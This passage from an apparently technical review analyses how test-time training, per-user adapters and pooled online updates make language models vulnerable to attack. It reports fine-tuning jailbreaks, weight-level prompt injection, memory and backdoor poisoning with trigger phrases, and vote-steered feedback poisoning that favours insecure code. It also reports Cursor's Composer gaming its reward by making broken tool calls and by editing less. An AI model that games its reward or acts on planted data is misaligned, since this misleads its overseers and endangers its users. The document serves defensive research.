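| Llama 3 70B | 4% | 8% | 94% | 92% |
| Average | 4% | 17% | 95% | 93% |

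Training on the request alone, with no harmful training data, raised the average from 4% to 17%. This result is weaker than it looks, because the 17% uses each model's best step count, chosen after seeing the results. If every model had used the same step count, the average would have been about 13% for one step, 10% for two, 7% for five and 6% for ten. With only 50 requests, one more success raises a model's score by two points. The two largest models barely changed, but Antonelli and colleagues did not tune the training settings separately for them and note that doing so might make the attack more effective. It is therefore uncertain whether size protects a model against this kind of training.

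The number of steps matters much less when the attacker supplies the data. After exactly five steps on the attacker's examples, the average success rate was 94.9%, compared with 95% in the best case. After a single step it was only 42.9%, and two of the models did not comply with any request. The attack does not depend on ten attempts either, since a single reply complied about 75% of the time on average with the attacker's examples, compared with about 1% without training.

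The effect also spread beyond the subject of the examples. Antonelli and colleagues sorted the requests into five categories, including cybercrime, violence and misinformation, and trained four models on examples from one category at a time. For almost every pair of categories, training on one gave a best-of-ten rate above 85% on the other. An operator could not solve the problem by blocking examples about the most dangerous subjects, because examples about less dangerous subjects would also weaken refusals on the most dangerous ones.

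After five steps of full fine-tuning on the attacker's examples, Qwen3 8B refused 0.1% of harmless requests, down from 12.8%. Llama 3 8B, trained for the same number of steps with an adapter, complied with far more harmful requests but also refused more harmless ones, 57.8% compared with 30.0% before. Training on such data can therefore make a model worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

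Garbled replies could have exaggerated these results. To see how easily they mislead an automatic grader, Antonelli and colleagues added 50 broken outputs from their own experiments to 300 replies that people had already labelled. The grader classified all 50 as harmful, and its accuracy fell from 91% to 78%, which is where the 13-point figure mentioned earlier comes from. One reply in seven in this test was broken by design, so the inflation in a real attack could be smaller or larger. A second grader, which checks only whether a reply is a real answer, caught all 50. The rates in the table count garbled replies as safe.

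The attack also worked on Tinker, a commercial service that fine-tunes adapters on request but does not run test-time training as a product. Antonelli and colleagues used it to attack GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model with 120 billion weights, for less than two dollars. After ten steps, the best-of-ten rate was 100% with the attacker's examples and 98% with the attacker's opening. Training on the request alone had no effect there. Tinker's customers choose the learning rate and the number of steps, but an operator running test-time training in a chat product would normally set them. Fewer or smaller steps would probably weaken the attack, but would also limit what the model could learn from honest users.

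All of these experiments reset the weights after every answer, but this did not affect the success rates because the attacker had already received the harmful answer. Resetting even makes a repeated attack more predictable, since each attempt begins from the same base weights. An attacker with a copy of an open-weight model can perfect the attack on that copy and expect the service to behave the same way. On a longer task, the attacker can also use more than one update, and Feng and colleagues study attacks that build up over a session.

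### How this differs from ordinary prompt injection

If a model discards its weight changes after each task, content injected into the weights lasts no longer than an ordinary prompt injection, in which planted text misleads a model whose weights are fixed. If both kinds of injection end with the task, they differ only in what happens during it.

The clearest difference is that training on an attacker's examples has a much stronger effect than putting them in the prompt. Antonelli and colleagues gave seven models the attacker's five examples as earlier turns of the conversation, without any training. The average best-of-ten rate was 10.9%, and five of the models refused every request. After five training steps on the same examples, the rate was 94.9%, so most of the harm came from the weight changes. The comparison favours training somewhat, because the researchers tuned the learning rates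 to make an attack succeed but did not rewrite the examples to work better as a prompt.

If an attacker wants the model to repeat an exact string, such as a web address, leaving it in the conversation probably works better than having the model train on it. Tandon and colleagues describe training on the input as a form of compression that keeps the important information and leaves out many details. Training is the greater threat when the attacker wants to change a general tendency, such as how readily the model refuses requests.

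If a fixed-weight model reads a page containing planted text, a moderator can delete the page and continue the task, but if the model has trained on the page, its influence lasts until the reset, even after the text has left the attention window. To remove that influence sooner, the operator would have to restore a copy of the weights from before the page and repeat the legitimate updates made since that copy. RW-TTT's version numbers would help with this, but only if the server kept the old versions. In the smaller version of End-to-End Test-Time Training, each copy takes about 176 megabytes, so saving all 128 versions for one long document would take about 22.5 gigabytes. Keeping every eighth version would reduce that to 2.8 gigabytes, but the operator might have to repeat up to seven extra updates.

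Defences against ordinary prompt injection often depend on where a text came from. *TRACER* (2026) trains models to distrust instructions that arrive through marked channels, such as search results or the output of a software tool. After one pass through training data that presented untrusted text as retrieved documents, a 7-billion-weight model followed planted instructions in an average of 9.4% of cases across four ways of presenting them. This rate measures how the model responds when it reads untrusted text, not what it learns when it trains on that text. A gradient step on the same text makes every word of it more probable, even if a label marks it as untrusted. A model may therefore refuse an instruction on a web page and still learn the page's claims about painkillers when it trains on the page.

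An operator could leave untrusted text in the conversation but exclude it from the updates, so the model can read it without training on it. The model loses little this way if the text is short. In End-to-End Test-Time Training, though, only the weights retain information from text that has left the attention window. If a user uploads a 300-page report from an unknown source and the operator excludes it from training, the model will have lost nearly all of the report by the time it reaches the last page.

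## Keeping the changes for one user, through a session or longer

To let the model use what it learns from one message in later ones, the operator has to keep the adapter from turn to turn instead of resetting the weights after every answer. A user who wants to change the model's behaviour can then add to the earlier weight changes with each message.

### How much the updates help an attacker

Feng and colleagues measured this effect on four open-weight chat models: Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each model went through 100 sessions of twelve turns, one session for each harmful request. The service trained the adapter on the first eleven messages but not on the twelfth, which was the harmful request. The table gives the attack success rates with updates on and in the matched frozen run.

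| Model | Single reply, updates off | Single reply, updates on | Best of ten, updates off | Best of ten, updates on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 72% | 67% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 63% | 69% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 31% | 20% | 51% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13% | 23% | 19% | 43% |

The updates raised the rate in every model, on average by 13.00 percentage points for a single reply and 22.25 points for best of ten. The two Qwen models complied at least half the time even without updates, because the conversation alone misled them. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B complied much less often in the same conversations without updates, but updates more than doubled their best-of-ten rates, from 20% to 51% and from 19% to 43%. A developer who tested Llama-3.1-8B only with fixed weights would therefore badly underestimate the risk of running it with a session adapter.

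The automatic grader is fairly reliable. It agreed with human labels on 96% of a sample of 200 replies. In all eight disagreements it counted a harmless reply as harmful, so the measured rates of harmful replies are probably a little too high. The same grader scored both runs, so the differences between the runs should be more accurate than the rates.

Most of this gain disappeared when the service trained the adapter on other text. Averaged over the four models, the best-of-ten rate was 43.75% with updates off and 66% when the service trained on the attacker's messages. It was 43.5% when the service trained on either harmless questions about the same subject or harmless instructions on other subjects, and 48.25% when it trained on harmful messages on other subjects. Individual models varied more. Llama-3.1-8B's rate rose from 20% to 30% with harmless questions about the same subject, and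 Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 69% to 58% with harmless instructions on other subjects. With 100 requests in each condition, differences of that size could be due to chance.

Two changes to the set-up made little difference to the conclusion. Letting the service skip messages that the model already predicts well changed the rates by at most four points, because it skipped no more than 2% of the attacker's messages. Shuffling the first eleven messages weakened the attack with and without updates, but the updates still added 16 to 26 points to the best-of-ten rate.

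The updates gave no consistent gain when Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other sets of multi-turn attack messages. In the first set, the change in the best-of-ten rate ranged from a fall of 16 points to a rise of four. In the second, no rate moved by more than 2.5 points. These sessions had five turns and so only four updates, compared with eleven in the main experiment. It is therefore unclear whether the updates failed to help because of what the messages contained or because there were fewer updates.

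### What the weights carry and what the conversation carries

Feng and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with conversations from one run and the adapter from the other to separate the effect of the weights from that of the conversation. Each cell gives the single-reply rate, then the best-of-ten rate.

| Conversation the model reads | Untrained adapter | Adapter from the attack session |
|---|---|---|
| From the run with updates off | 59% / 67% | 66% / 71% |
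| From the run with updates on | 60% / 80% | 73% / 85% |
| None, only the final request | 1% / 5% | 8% / 35% |

For a single reply, changing only the adapter added seven points, changing only the conversation added one, and changing both added 14. With ten attempts, the conversation had the larger effect, adding 13 points alone while the adapter alone added four. Both conversations had the same user messages and differed only in the model's replies. In the run with updates on, the model wrote its replies with weights that were already changing, and those replies made later compliance more likely.

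An operator who discovers an attack halfway through a session might delete the adapter but leave the chat open. With that combination (second row, first column), the model still complied with 80% of requests within ten attempts, compared with 67% when the weights had never changed. The operator has to delete the altered replies as well.

The bottom row repeats the earlier figures for the adapter alone. Training made the model much more willing to help with one particular request, and the gain was still large when measured within ten attempts. On the other 99 requests, the adapter raised compliance only from 1% to 2.1%. The 2.1% is for single replies, and ten attempts might reveal more spread to other requests.

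The effect may have been narrow because of the kind of attack, not because of how session adapters work in general. The attack that Antonelli and colleagues tested spread to almost every category of request, but their attacker supplied the beginnings of answers as well as questions, whereas the attacker in the session experiment supplied only questions. An operator who trains on worked examples from users should probably expect the wider effect.

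### From a session to the life of an account

An operator may keep a user's adapter after the chat closes so that the model still follows the user's preferences in later sessions. A user who sends 20 requests a day would get about 22,000 answers from the adapted model in three years. There seems to be no published experiment that poisons a per-user adapter in one session and measures the effect in another. Estimates for long retention therefore have to be inferred from the session results and from attacks on assistants that store text.

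The condition with no conversation is the closest measurement of what happens when a user opens a new chat, where the old conversation is gone but the adapter remains. In that condition, Qwen3-8B complied with 35% of requests within ten attempts, compared with 85% while the conversation was still there. Ending the conversation would probably remove much of the attack's strength even if the operator kept the adapter. These figures come from one model that received the request straight after the last update, and the effect might be weaker for a returning attacker if ordinary messages had come in between.

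The attacker would also have more time. A twelve-turn session allowed eleven updates, while an account that receives 20 messages a day allows 600 updates a month. The session results do not show whether the effect would keep growing over hundreds of updates or level off after a few dozen. An attacker could also space messages far apart, so a check that examines one session at a time might miss a slow build-up.

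Researchers have built systems that keep one user's weight changes for a long time. *Small Is Enough* (2026) describes InMyStyle, which trains and stores one LoRA adapter per person so that a model can rewrite AI-edited text in that person's own style. *MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learns from one user's work, and tests it in two simulations, of 30 and 14 workdays. The agent updates its weights only when the user is likely to be away: during set sleeping hours, after 30 minutes without keyboard or mouse activity, or during a meeting in the user's calendar. It also waits until it has collected enough examples, so an update can come days after the events it learns from. That delay would give an operator who was checking for planted pages time to remove one before the model trains on it.

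In *WASP* (Xie, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a second network, called a hypernetwork, reads the user's latest messages and writes the weights of that user's adapter. WASP takes no gradient step while in use, so it is not strictly test-time training, but its operator still has to decide how long to keep the changes. The system carries a compact record of the user from one update to the next. Before each update, it mixes the old record with the original starting values in proportions learned during training. This mixing makes old content fade, like the decay rule described earlier, but the operator does not choose how fast.

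In one test of WASP, Xie and colleagues gave the system two batches of film ratings. The second batch reversed some of the user's genre preferences and did not mention others. The adapter followed the reversals and kept the unmentioned preferences. A planted preference that the user never contradicts would probably survive too, although this test covered only one later update.

Harmless use might also weaken a model over time. The evidence here comes from assistants that store text and keep their weights fixed:

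- *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) describes agents that turn a request meant for one occasion into a permanent and insecure habit, with no attacker involved.
- *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that assistants with harmless stored memories complied with more harmful requests than the same assistants without memory, in most categories. Systems that stored detailed episodes lost more safety than systems that stored short abstract notes.
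- *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) measured attack success every 20 steps while agents reused their own past experience. The rate rose sharply at first and stayed high, no model returned to its starting level, and safety kept declining in runs of more than 800 steps.

It is uncertain whether adapters drift the same way. In the session experiment, eleven updates on harmless text left the average attack success rate almost unchanged, which is some evidence that they don't. But a user who sends 20 messages a day would reach eleven updates in less than a day, and the agents in the third study kept getting worse for hundreds of steps.

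### Users who steer their own copy, and users whom someone else misleads

An attack on a per-user adapter can come from the account's owner or from a third party, and the two cases need different defences. In the session experiment, the attacker was the user. A user who wants a harmful answer trains their own copy of the model until it gives one. Keeping adapters separate protects other customers, because their weights never change, but it doesn't protect the people the user intends to harm with the answer.

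Retention changes this attacker's effort more than the outcome. With session resets, the attacker has to send the preparatory messages again in each new session, but with per-user accumulation they could send them once and return later, or sell the login to someone else. The saved adapter would be of limited use, since it would help mainly with requests like the ones that trained it.

In the other case, the user is the victim of a third party who plants text in an email, web page or shared file that the user's assistant reads. Whether the planted text reaches the weights again depends on what the system trains on. InMyStyle computes its loss only on text that the user wrote. The text to be rewritten stays in the input as context, but the model never trains to predict it.

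Untrusted text could also affect the weights less directly in a system like OpenClaw-RL (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which trains an agent on what happens after each of its actions, such as the user's reply or the output of a program the agent ran. A separate model scores the action from that evidence and condenses any correction it contains into a short hint. The agent then trains to answer more as it would have if it had seen the hint. A rule against training on untrusted text may still be necessary, even though the agent does not have to predict the words of the reply or the program output. If a tool returned a web page worded like a correction, the scoring model could mistake it for one and turn it into a hint. This is an inference from the design. Wang and colleagues tested how well the agent learns preferences, not whether a page can mislead it.

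Third parties can influence a user's later sessions by attacking stored text. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), outside content led assistants to save a false memory about the user, which affected the assistants' behaviour in later conversations after the original content was gone. The attack worked on proprietary models including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *MemoryDojo* found that planted text influenced later tasks in all five memory systems it tested. When the researchers planted the text halfway through, after earlier sessions had filled the memory, the effect dropped most in one system and stayed strong in three others, so an account with a long history is not necessarily safer than a new one.

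Planted text can be true. *Is it my preference?* (2026) describes an attack on agents that read one another's posts. A post truthfully reports what its author's own user likes, and the victim's agent stores this as the victim's own preference. Checks for false statements miss this because the post is true. An adapter seems at least as prone to this mistake, because a gradient step on "I always buy this painkiller" makes the sentence more probable without recording who said it.

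These results may still overstate the danger to adapters. A memory system saves the planted sentence as text and can show it to the model word for word, whereas Tandon and colleagues' system almost never recovered an isolated string from its weights. A third party may also get only one page into the training, and in the session experiment the attacker gained no consistent benefit in conversations with only four updates.

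There are also reasons to expect the opposite. In End-to-End Test-Time Training, a single page of 20K tokens produces about 20 updates. The narrow effect also does little to protect a victim, because the attacker chooses the subject. If a page about headaches changes only what the model recommends for headaches, the user gets the altered advice when they need help with a headache, and tests on other subjects look normal. Nobody can read an adapter and delete a false entry, as a user can with a list of saved notes.

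### What separate adapters confine

If only Ana's conversations train Ana's adapter, and only Ana receives answers from it, then text planted in Ana's conversations cannot change the weights that answer Ben. This isolation protects Ben without a filter, however clever the planted text is, but it assumes that the server never mixes up the two adapters. The ownership rules of Yang and colleagues are meant to prevent such mix-ups.

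The argument depends on whose text can train the adapter and who receives its answers, and these two groups can differ greatly in size. A separate adapter limits who receives the answers only if the account really belongs to one person, and it doesn't limit whose text can train the adapter.

| What the adapter serves | Whose text can train it | Who receives its answers |
|---|---|---|
| One person's chat, trained on typed messages | That person, and the authors of anything they paste | That person |
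| One person's agent with access to email and messages | Anyone who can write to that person | That person, and anyone the agent writes to |
| A family or office account | Every member, and the authors of what they paste | Every member |
| A company's assistant on its website, with one adapter for the company | Every customer | Every customer |

The case in the second row is more common than it may look. Xia and colleagues describe OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that can connect to more than 20 messaging channels. If such an agent trained on all incoming messages, a stranger could influence the adapter by sending one. The agent also replies on its owner's behalf, so the planted sentence about the painkiller could affect an email it drafts to the owner's mother, even though she has no account.

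The members of a shared account may not know whose pasted page caused a problem, and they all lose their adapter if the operator deletes it. The operator can reduce these difficulties by keeping one adapter per login or per device, but the model then learns more slowly about the group's common work. A family that shares one login on one tablet would still share an adapter.

The last row describes pooled updates, like the company account described earlier. Researchers have described attacks on shared text memory. In *MemoryGraft* (2025), the attacker supplies files containing unsafe procedures, which the agent saves as successful past experience. The attacker's stated goals include affecting the agent's future users. *Is it my preference?* also mentions MURMUR, an attack that contaminates the state shared by members of a group. The definitions imply that a similar attack could work through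 shared weights, although neither paper tests one.

Isolation can also fail if the private adapters depend on shared parts. WASP's hypernetwork learns from many users' data before it writes anyone's adapter, so whoever can influence that data can influence every adapter the network writes. How much this matters depends on how much the adapters differ. Xie and colleagues tested two hypernetworks, measuring how similar each one's adapters were across users. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction. WASP's adapters had a similarity of 0.572. Those from the earlier method in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) had a similarity of 0.998, so nearly everything in each user's private adapter comes from the shared network.

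### What isolation costs

Storing one adapter per user is affordable. WASP keeps 8.7 megabytes for each user, however long their history is, so a million users take up 8.7 terabytes. The smaller version of End-to-End Test-Time Training has 176 megabytes of changing weights, so it would need 176 terabytes for a million users.

Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, trained separate adapters for many users and measured how much these had in common, looking for a way to store less. A set of 32 directions, learned from one group of users, captured between 54.1% and 67.9% of the changes in other users' adapters, compared with 0.78% for random sets of the same size. Much of what each private adapter stores is therefore also in other users' adapters.

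Their system, LINEUP, stores one copy of the common parts for all users and adjusts eight numbers for each user, whereas the private adapters in their comparison have 4.19 million. It also uses the user's history to choose which of the common parts to apply. At four bytes each, the eight numbers take 32 bytes per user, or 32 megabytes for a million users, not counting the histories.

A smaller private part may also limit the damage from planted text. If the text can change only eight numbers, it can push the model only in the eight directions that the shared parts allow. But planted text in the history could still change which shared parts the system selects. Sui and colleagues measured the quality of personalization but did not measure resistance to attack.

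The amount of computation depends on how the operator updates the adapter. Xie and colleagues calculate that once the user's history reaches 20K tokens, fitting a new private adapter takes more than 100 times as much computation as a WASP update. That comparison is unfavourable to private adapters because it refits each one on the whole history at every update. The service that Feng and colleagues study takes one step on the latest message, so the computation per update does not grow with the history.

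Serving private adapters becomes harder when one person has two sessions open. If a phone and a laptop both update the same adapter, they may start from the same version and produce different new ones, and the server then has to put the updates in order or discard one. Yang and colleagues designed their server for changes that belong to a single request, and note that immediate updates shared between requests need extra coordination. When open sessions share an adapter, a page the user opens on the laptop can also affect an answer on the phone a few seconds later. MetaClaw avoids most of these problems by updating only while the user is away.

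A model kept for one user also learns only from that user. Wang and colleagues simulated a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher who each used an agent for their own part of the same homework. They counted the sessions until the agent's first reply met that person's preferences in three consecutive sessions. This took an average of 10.3 sessions when all three shared one model and 15.0 when each had a separate model. An assistant that kept text notes with the Mem0 program and never changed its weights needed 15.1 sessions with separate users, about the same as with private weight updates.

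Keeping each person's changes separate may hurt performance less in practice. The three simulated people wanted compatible things, which Wang and colleagues suggest is why sharing helped. The shared model also received examples from all three, so it could collect the 16 needed for each training step sooner. If people's preferences conflict, sharing a model might not help them, or could make the model worse for everyone.

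Running the adapter on the user's own device, as Xie and colleagues suggest for WASP, avoids central storage and keeps the user's messages private. But the operator then cannot inspect the adapter or restore an earlier copy without the user's cooperation.

### Deleting one user's adapter

If the model starts answering Ana strangely, the operator can delete her private adapter, and the model answers her next message with the base weights. Ben's answers don't change, and nobody has to find the message that caused the problem. With pooled weights, a rollback affects everyone. The operator can also delete the adapter when a user closes an account and wants the service to keep nothing it learned about them.

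Ana, however, loses everything the model learned about her work, perhaps over several years. The operator can limit this loss by saving dated copies. Twelve monthly copies of a WASP-sized record take about 104 megabytes per user. If the planted page arrived in June, the operator can restore the copy from the end of May, and Ana loses only what the model learned after that. Repeating a month of her legitimate updates from saved messages would take about 600 steps at 20 messages a day. Unlike deleting the whole adapter, restoring a copy requires the operator to know when the page arrived.

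Deleting the adapter removes the planted content only if nothing else contains it. MetaClaw also keeps a library of written instructions that it derives from its failures, and each version includes all the earlier ones. An instruction that the agent wrote because of a planted page would therefore remain after the operator deleted the weight changes. LINEUP sets a user's eight numbers from their stored history before adjusting them. If the operator deletes the numbers but leaves the page in the history, the system can produce a similar adapter from that history.

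A user's data is harder to remove from the shared parts. Xie and colleagues trained both WASP's hypernetwork and the model underneath it on data from many users. If an operator includes Ana's conversations in that training, deleting her 8.7 megabytes does not remove the influence of those conversations, or of anything planted in them, from the hypernetwork that generates everyone else's adapters.

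## Pooling the changes across users

Pooling lets customers benefit from one another's messages. If forty customers of a phone company report a new fault on Monday, the next customer with that fault may get a better answer on Tuesday. But if somebody plants a false remedy in those conversations, that customer may get it instead.

### How one stream of updates serves everyone

A service can update its shared weights continuously on the questions that arrive. Test-time reinforcement learning, the majority-vote method that Khattar and colleagues examined, needs neither correct answers nor feedback from users. Each sampled answer y to a question earns a reward:

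r(y) = 1 if y agrees with the most common answer, and 0 otherwise

The training program then moves the weights in the direction of the average of r(y) × ∇log p(y | question), which makes the rewarded answers more probable. Each step in the experiments used eight questions. If these came from eight different people, the next person would get an answer from weights that all eight had changed. With no harmful questions in the stream, 250 steps raised accuracy on competition maths from 24.0% to 37.7% for Qwen2.5 1.5B and from 6.5% to 14.0% for Llama 3 8B.

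Other operators train on how people react to the model's answers and release a new version every few hours. The company behind Cursor, a code editor with built-in language models, has described two products that work this way.

### What Cursor gained and what went wrong

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept with one key. According to Jain and two colleagues (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, it handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor trains it on whether people accept the suggestions. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

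0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward for a suggestion is positive only when p, the probability that the user accepts it, is above 25%, so training pushes the model to make no suggestion when p is below that. The real reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The method needs fresh data because the gradient formula is valid only for suggestions that the current version produced. Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step. At 400 million requests a day, that is roughly 25 to 33 million requests per version. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

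Cursor uses a similar process for Composer, a model that writes and edits code as an agent. In the March 2026 post *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens from people's use of the current version, converts their reactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, and tests the result before releasing it. In a live comparison between versions, the agent's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and Cursor, which sells the product, reported them without margins of error.

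Composer learned two ways to avoid penalties during training. It often has to call software tools, for example to read a file, and the training program at first discarded examples with invalid calls. Composer therefore learned to make broken calls on tasks it would probably fail, since it then received no negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. Part of the reward also depended on the model's edits, and Composer could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. It edited less and less until the team noticed the trend and changed the reward.

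A flaw in the reward changed the model's behaviour without any attack on the system, and a pool gives every user the changed model. Jackson and colleagues argue that such faults are easier to catch in live use than in simulated training, because people trying to get work done object when the model cheats. That is reasonable for faults users can see, but their objections give less protection against someone who deliberately votes dishonestly, or against insecure code that looks fine to the person who accepts it. Neither post discusses hostile users or describes a rollback.

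Frequent releases do not reset the model. Each version serves for only a few hours, but training adjusts the weights of the version already in use, so whatever the model learned in one cycle passes into the next. Slowing the cycle would leave more time to inspect the data, but Jackson and colleagues warn that training on data from an older version is harder and makes the model more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

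### The argument that dilution protects a pool

An operator might still expect a large pool to be safe because each person contributes so little to it. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, describe this as a common assumption about models that learn from user feedback. The argument has three premises:

- Each user supplies a small share of the gradient.
- A user's influence on the model's behaviour grows in proportion to that share.
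- Attackers control few accounts.

If all three hold, attackers have little influence. The operator can enforce a limit on each user's share by clipping. Let g_u be the gradient from everything user u has sent since the last update. If its length (its norm) exceeds a fixed limit C, the training program scales it down to C. It then averages the clipped gradients of all n users and takes one step:

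W_new = W − η × (1/n) × Σ clip(g_u)

Suppose attackers control a of the n accounts. Each of their gradients has length at most C, so the sum of them has length at most aC, which they reach if they all push in the same direction. The attackers therefore move the weights by at most

ηCa/n

With 1,000 users, one attacker can move the weights by at most 0.001ηC per step, a thousandth of what all the users could do if they pushed in the same direction. A hundred attackers can move them by up to 0.1ηC.

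The operator has to clip each user's total, because clipping each message separately would let someone who sends 50 messages count 50 times. The bound also holds only for a plain gradient step. Adam-type optimizers divide each weight's gradient by a running measure of its recent size, so a tiny gradient can move a weight that honest users hardly affect by almost a full step. Feng and colleagues trained their session adapters with AdamW, an optimizer of this type, and an operator who used it to pool changes could not rely on the bound ηCa/n.

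Small movements also add up. One account that pushes in the same direction at every step can move the weights by a total of ηC after 1,000 steps, and a hundred accounts pushing together can do so after ten. At one update every five hours, that takes about 208 days for one account and about two days for a hundred.

Honest users do not necessarily cancel this movement. Most of them ask about things like spreadsheets, recipes or train times, and the gradients from those messages have almost no component in the direction that makes the model recommend a particular painkiller, so they leave the planted change in place. As an extreme case, suppose that 900 honest gradients of length C point in unrelated directions. Their sum has a length of about √900 × C = 30C, so they contribute about 0.03C to the average over all 1,000 users, whereas 100 coordinated attackers contribute 0.1C. Real users' gradients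 have more in common than that, but the shared part may be unrelated to painkillers.

Honest users cancel the planted advice only if their messages push the weights the other way. If 30 honest users out of the 1,000 ask about headaches, and each one's gradient opposes the planted advice at half strength, together they offset about 15 attackers. If no honest user asks about headaches, nothing offsets the attackers.

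### A fixed number of poisoned examples can be enough

Experiments on poisoned training data test how much an attacker's influence depends on their share of the data. The largest is in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). None of the three attack studies in the table changed a model that the public was using. Cursor's posts describe live pools but no attack on them.

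| Study | Source of the unwanted data | Its share of the training data | Live pooled updates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Documents or question-and-answer pairs written by the attacker | As little as 0.00016% of tokens | No, fixed data sets |
| Hillel and colleagues | Simulated prompts and votes from an ordinary user | From about 1% | No, one training run on a fixed log |
| Khattar and colleagues | Questions mixed into a shared stream | 37.5% in the main runs | No, continuous updates in a laboratory |
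| Jackson and colleagues | No attacker | None reported | Yes |

Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Larger models trained on more text, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text, each made of a piece of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They wanted to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They trained 72 models, with three runs of each configuration.

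At every model size, 250 documents created the backdoor and 100 did not. The attack worked about equally well on the 13-billion-weight model and the smallest one, although the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the larger model's tokens and 0.0035% of the smaller model's. If influence depended only on the share of tokens, the larger model should have been far harder to poison.

The same held when the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained it to refuse harmful requests, but added poisoned examples in which it complied if the request contained a trigger. Raising the amount of ordinary data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. The pattern was the same for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, although the attack needed more poisoned examples than it did for Llama.

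These results are compatible with the clipping bound once the number of training steps is taken into account. Llama trained in batches of 32, so one poisoned example made up about a thirty-second of the examples in its step. Adding clean data created more steps without weakening the poisoned ones, because clean data directly dilutes a poisoned example only when both are in the same step.

Suppose a service collects 10,000 messages a day, of which ten are poisoned, and clips each message's gradient to C. If it trains on all of them in one step with learning rate η, the poison moves the weights by at most 10/10,000 × ηC = 0.001ηC. If it trains in 313 batches of about 32 at the same learning rate, the poison can move them by up to 10/32 × ηC = 0.31ηC over the day, but the model also learns about 300 times as much from honest messages. Diluting the poison with larger batches therefore slows learning,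 and raising the learning rate to compensate strengthens the poison again. Souly and colleagues found that attacks required more poisoned examples at lower learning rates.

Earlier clean training may not help much either. The researchers took three versions of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, saved about a quarter of the way through its original training, halfway through, and just before the end. They trained each version at the same learning rate on batches of entirely poisoned text. After four batches, all three had learned to switch from English to German after a trigger, with a high success rate.

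In other runs on Pythia, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total when the researchers packed many into one batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model has to take several steps on the poisoned text to learn the behaviour. If so, an attacker may do better by sending a few messages before every update than by sending them all at once. The effect appeared only when poisoned text filled a large part of the batch, which would be unusual in a big pool.

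A chat service may be harder to poison than these experiments suggest, for two reasons. The attacker in the experiments wrote the whole training example, including the model's side of the exchange, which many services do not let users do. The planted behaviours were also simple, and all of them depended on a trigger that no honest user would type, so the clean data contained nothing to counteract them. Clean data would partly counteract an attempt to change the answer to a common question.

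### Steering a pool with votes

Hillel and colleagues studied an attacker with much less control, who can only send prompts and vote on the replies. Because the model writes every reply, the attacker first has to get it to produce the statement they want to plant. The attacker asks it to flip a coin and give the true statement for heads and the planted one for tails, then votes for the reply if it gives the planted statement and against it if it gives the true one.

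The coin helps the attack by making both replies about equally likely. If the model never wrote the planted statement, the attacker couldn't vote for it, and if the model always wrote it, training would have little left to change. GPT-5 wrote the planted statement in 43% of attempts, and Qwen 2.5 7B in about 47%.

For the main tests, the researchers fine-tuned Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model, on 2,000 examples of feedback. The attack supplied 10% of these, and the rest came from an ordinary feedback data set. One target was an invented animal called a wag. The model chose the false answer, that wags exist, in 5% of multiple-choice questions before the attack and in 51% afterwards. The figure was 65% if the attacker's prompt also contained the question "What is a Wag?", and 97% when the researchers wrote the training examples directly, as an attacker inside the company could.

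Hillel and colleagues then varied the amounts of poisoned and ordinary feedback in tests of fake financial news. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time, compared with 34% without any poisoning. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, as in the work of Souly and colleagues. Hillel and colleagues hypothesize that ordinary feedback mostly changes the weights in directions unrelated to the attack. That matches the reasoning about honest gradients above, but they did not measure the gradients.

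The attack was much weaker when the model had to write an answer in its own words. For the invented animal and the fake news, the model went back to its original answers in runs with up to 5,000 examples, even when 40% of them were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, the planted claim appeared in 16% of answers. Replacing the training method, KTO, with another common one, DPO, also reduced the effect, to 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones. The paper treats the results for the two methods as comparable, but 11% is far below the 51% for KTO on multiple-choice questions.

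Insecure code was an exception. The attacker voted for programs that switch off the check on a website's security certificate, which lets others intercept the connection. With 200 poisoned examples among 2,000, the model wrote the insecure version in 60% of open-ended programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to get a model to favor something it can already do than to teach it a new claim. This result is the more worrying one for a coding assistant that learns from its users' choices, because the model can already do most of the damage an attacker could want.

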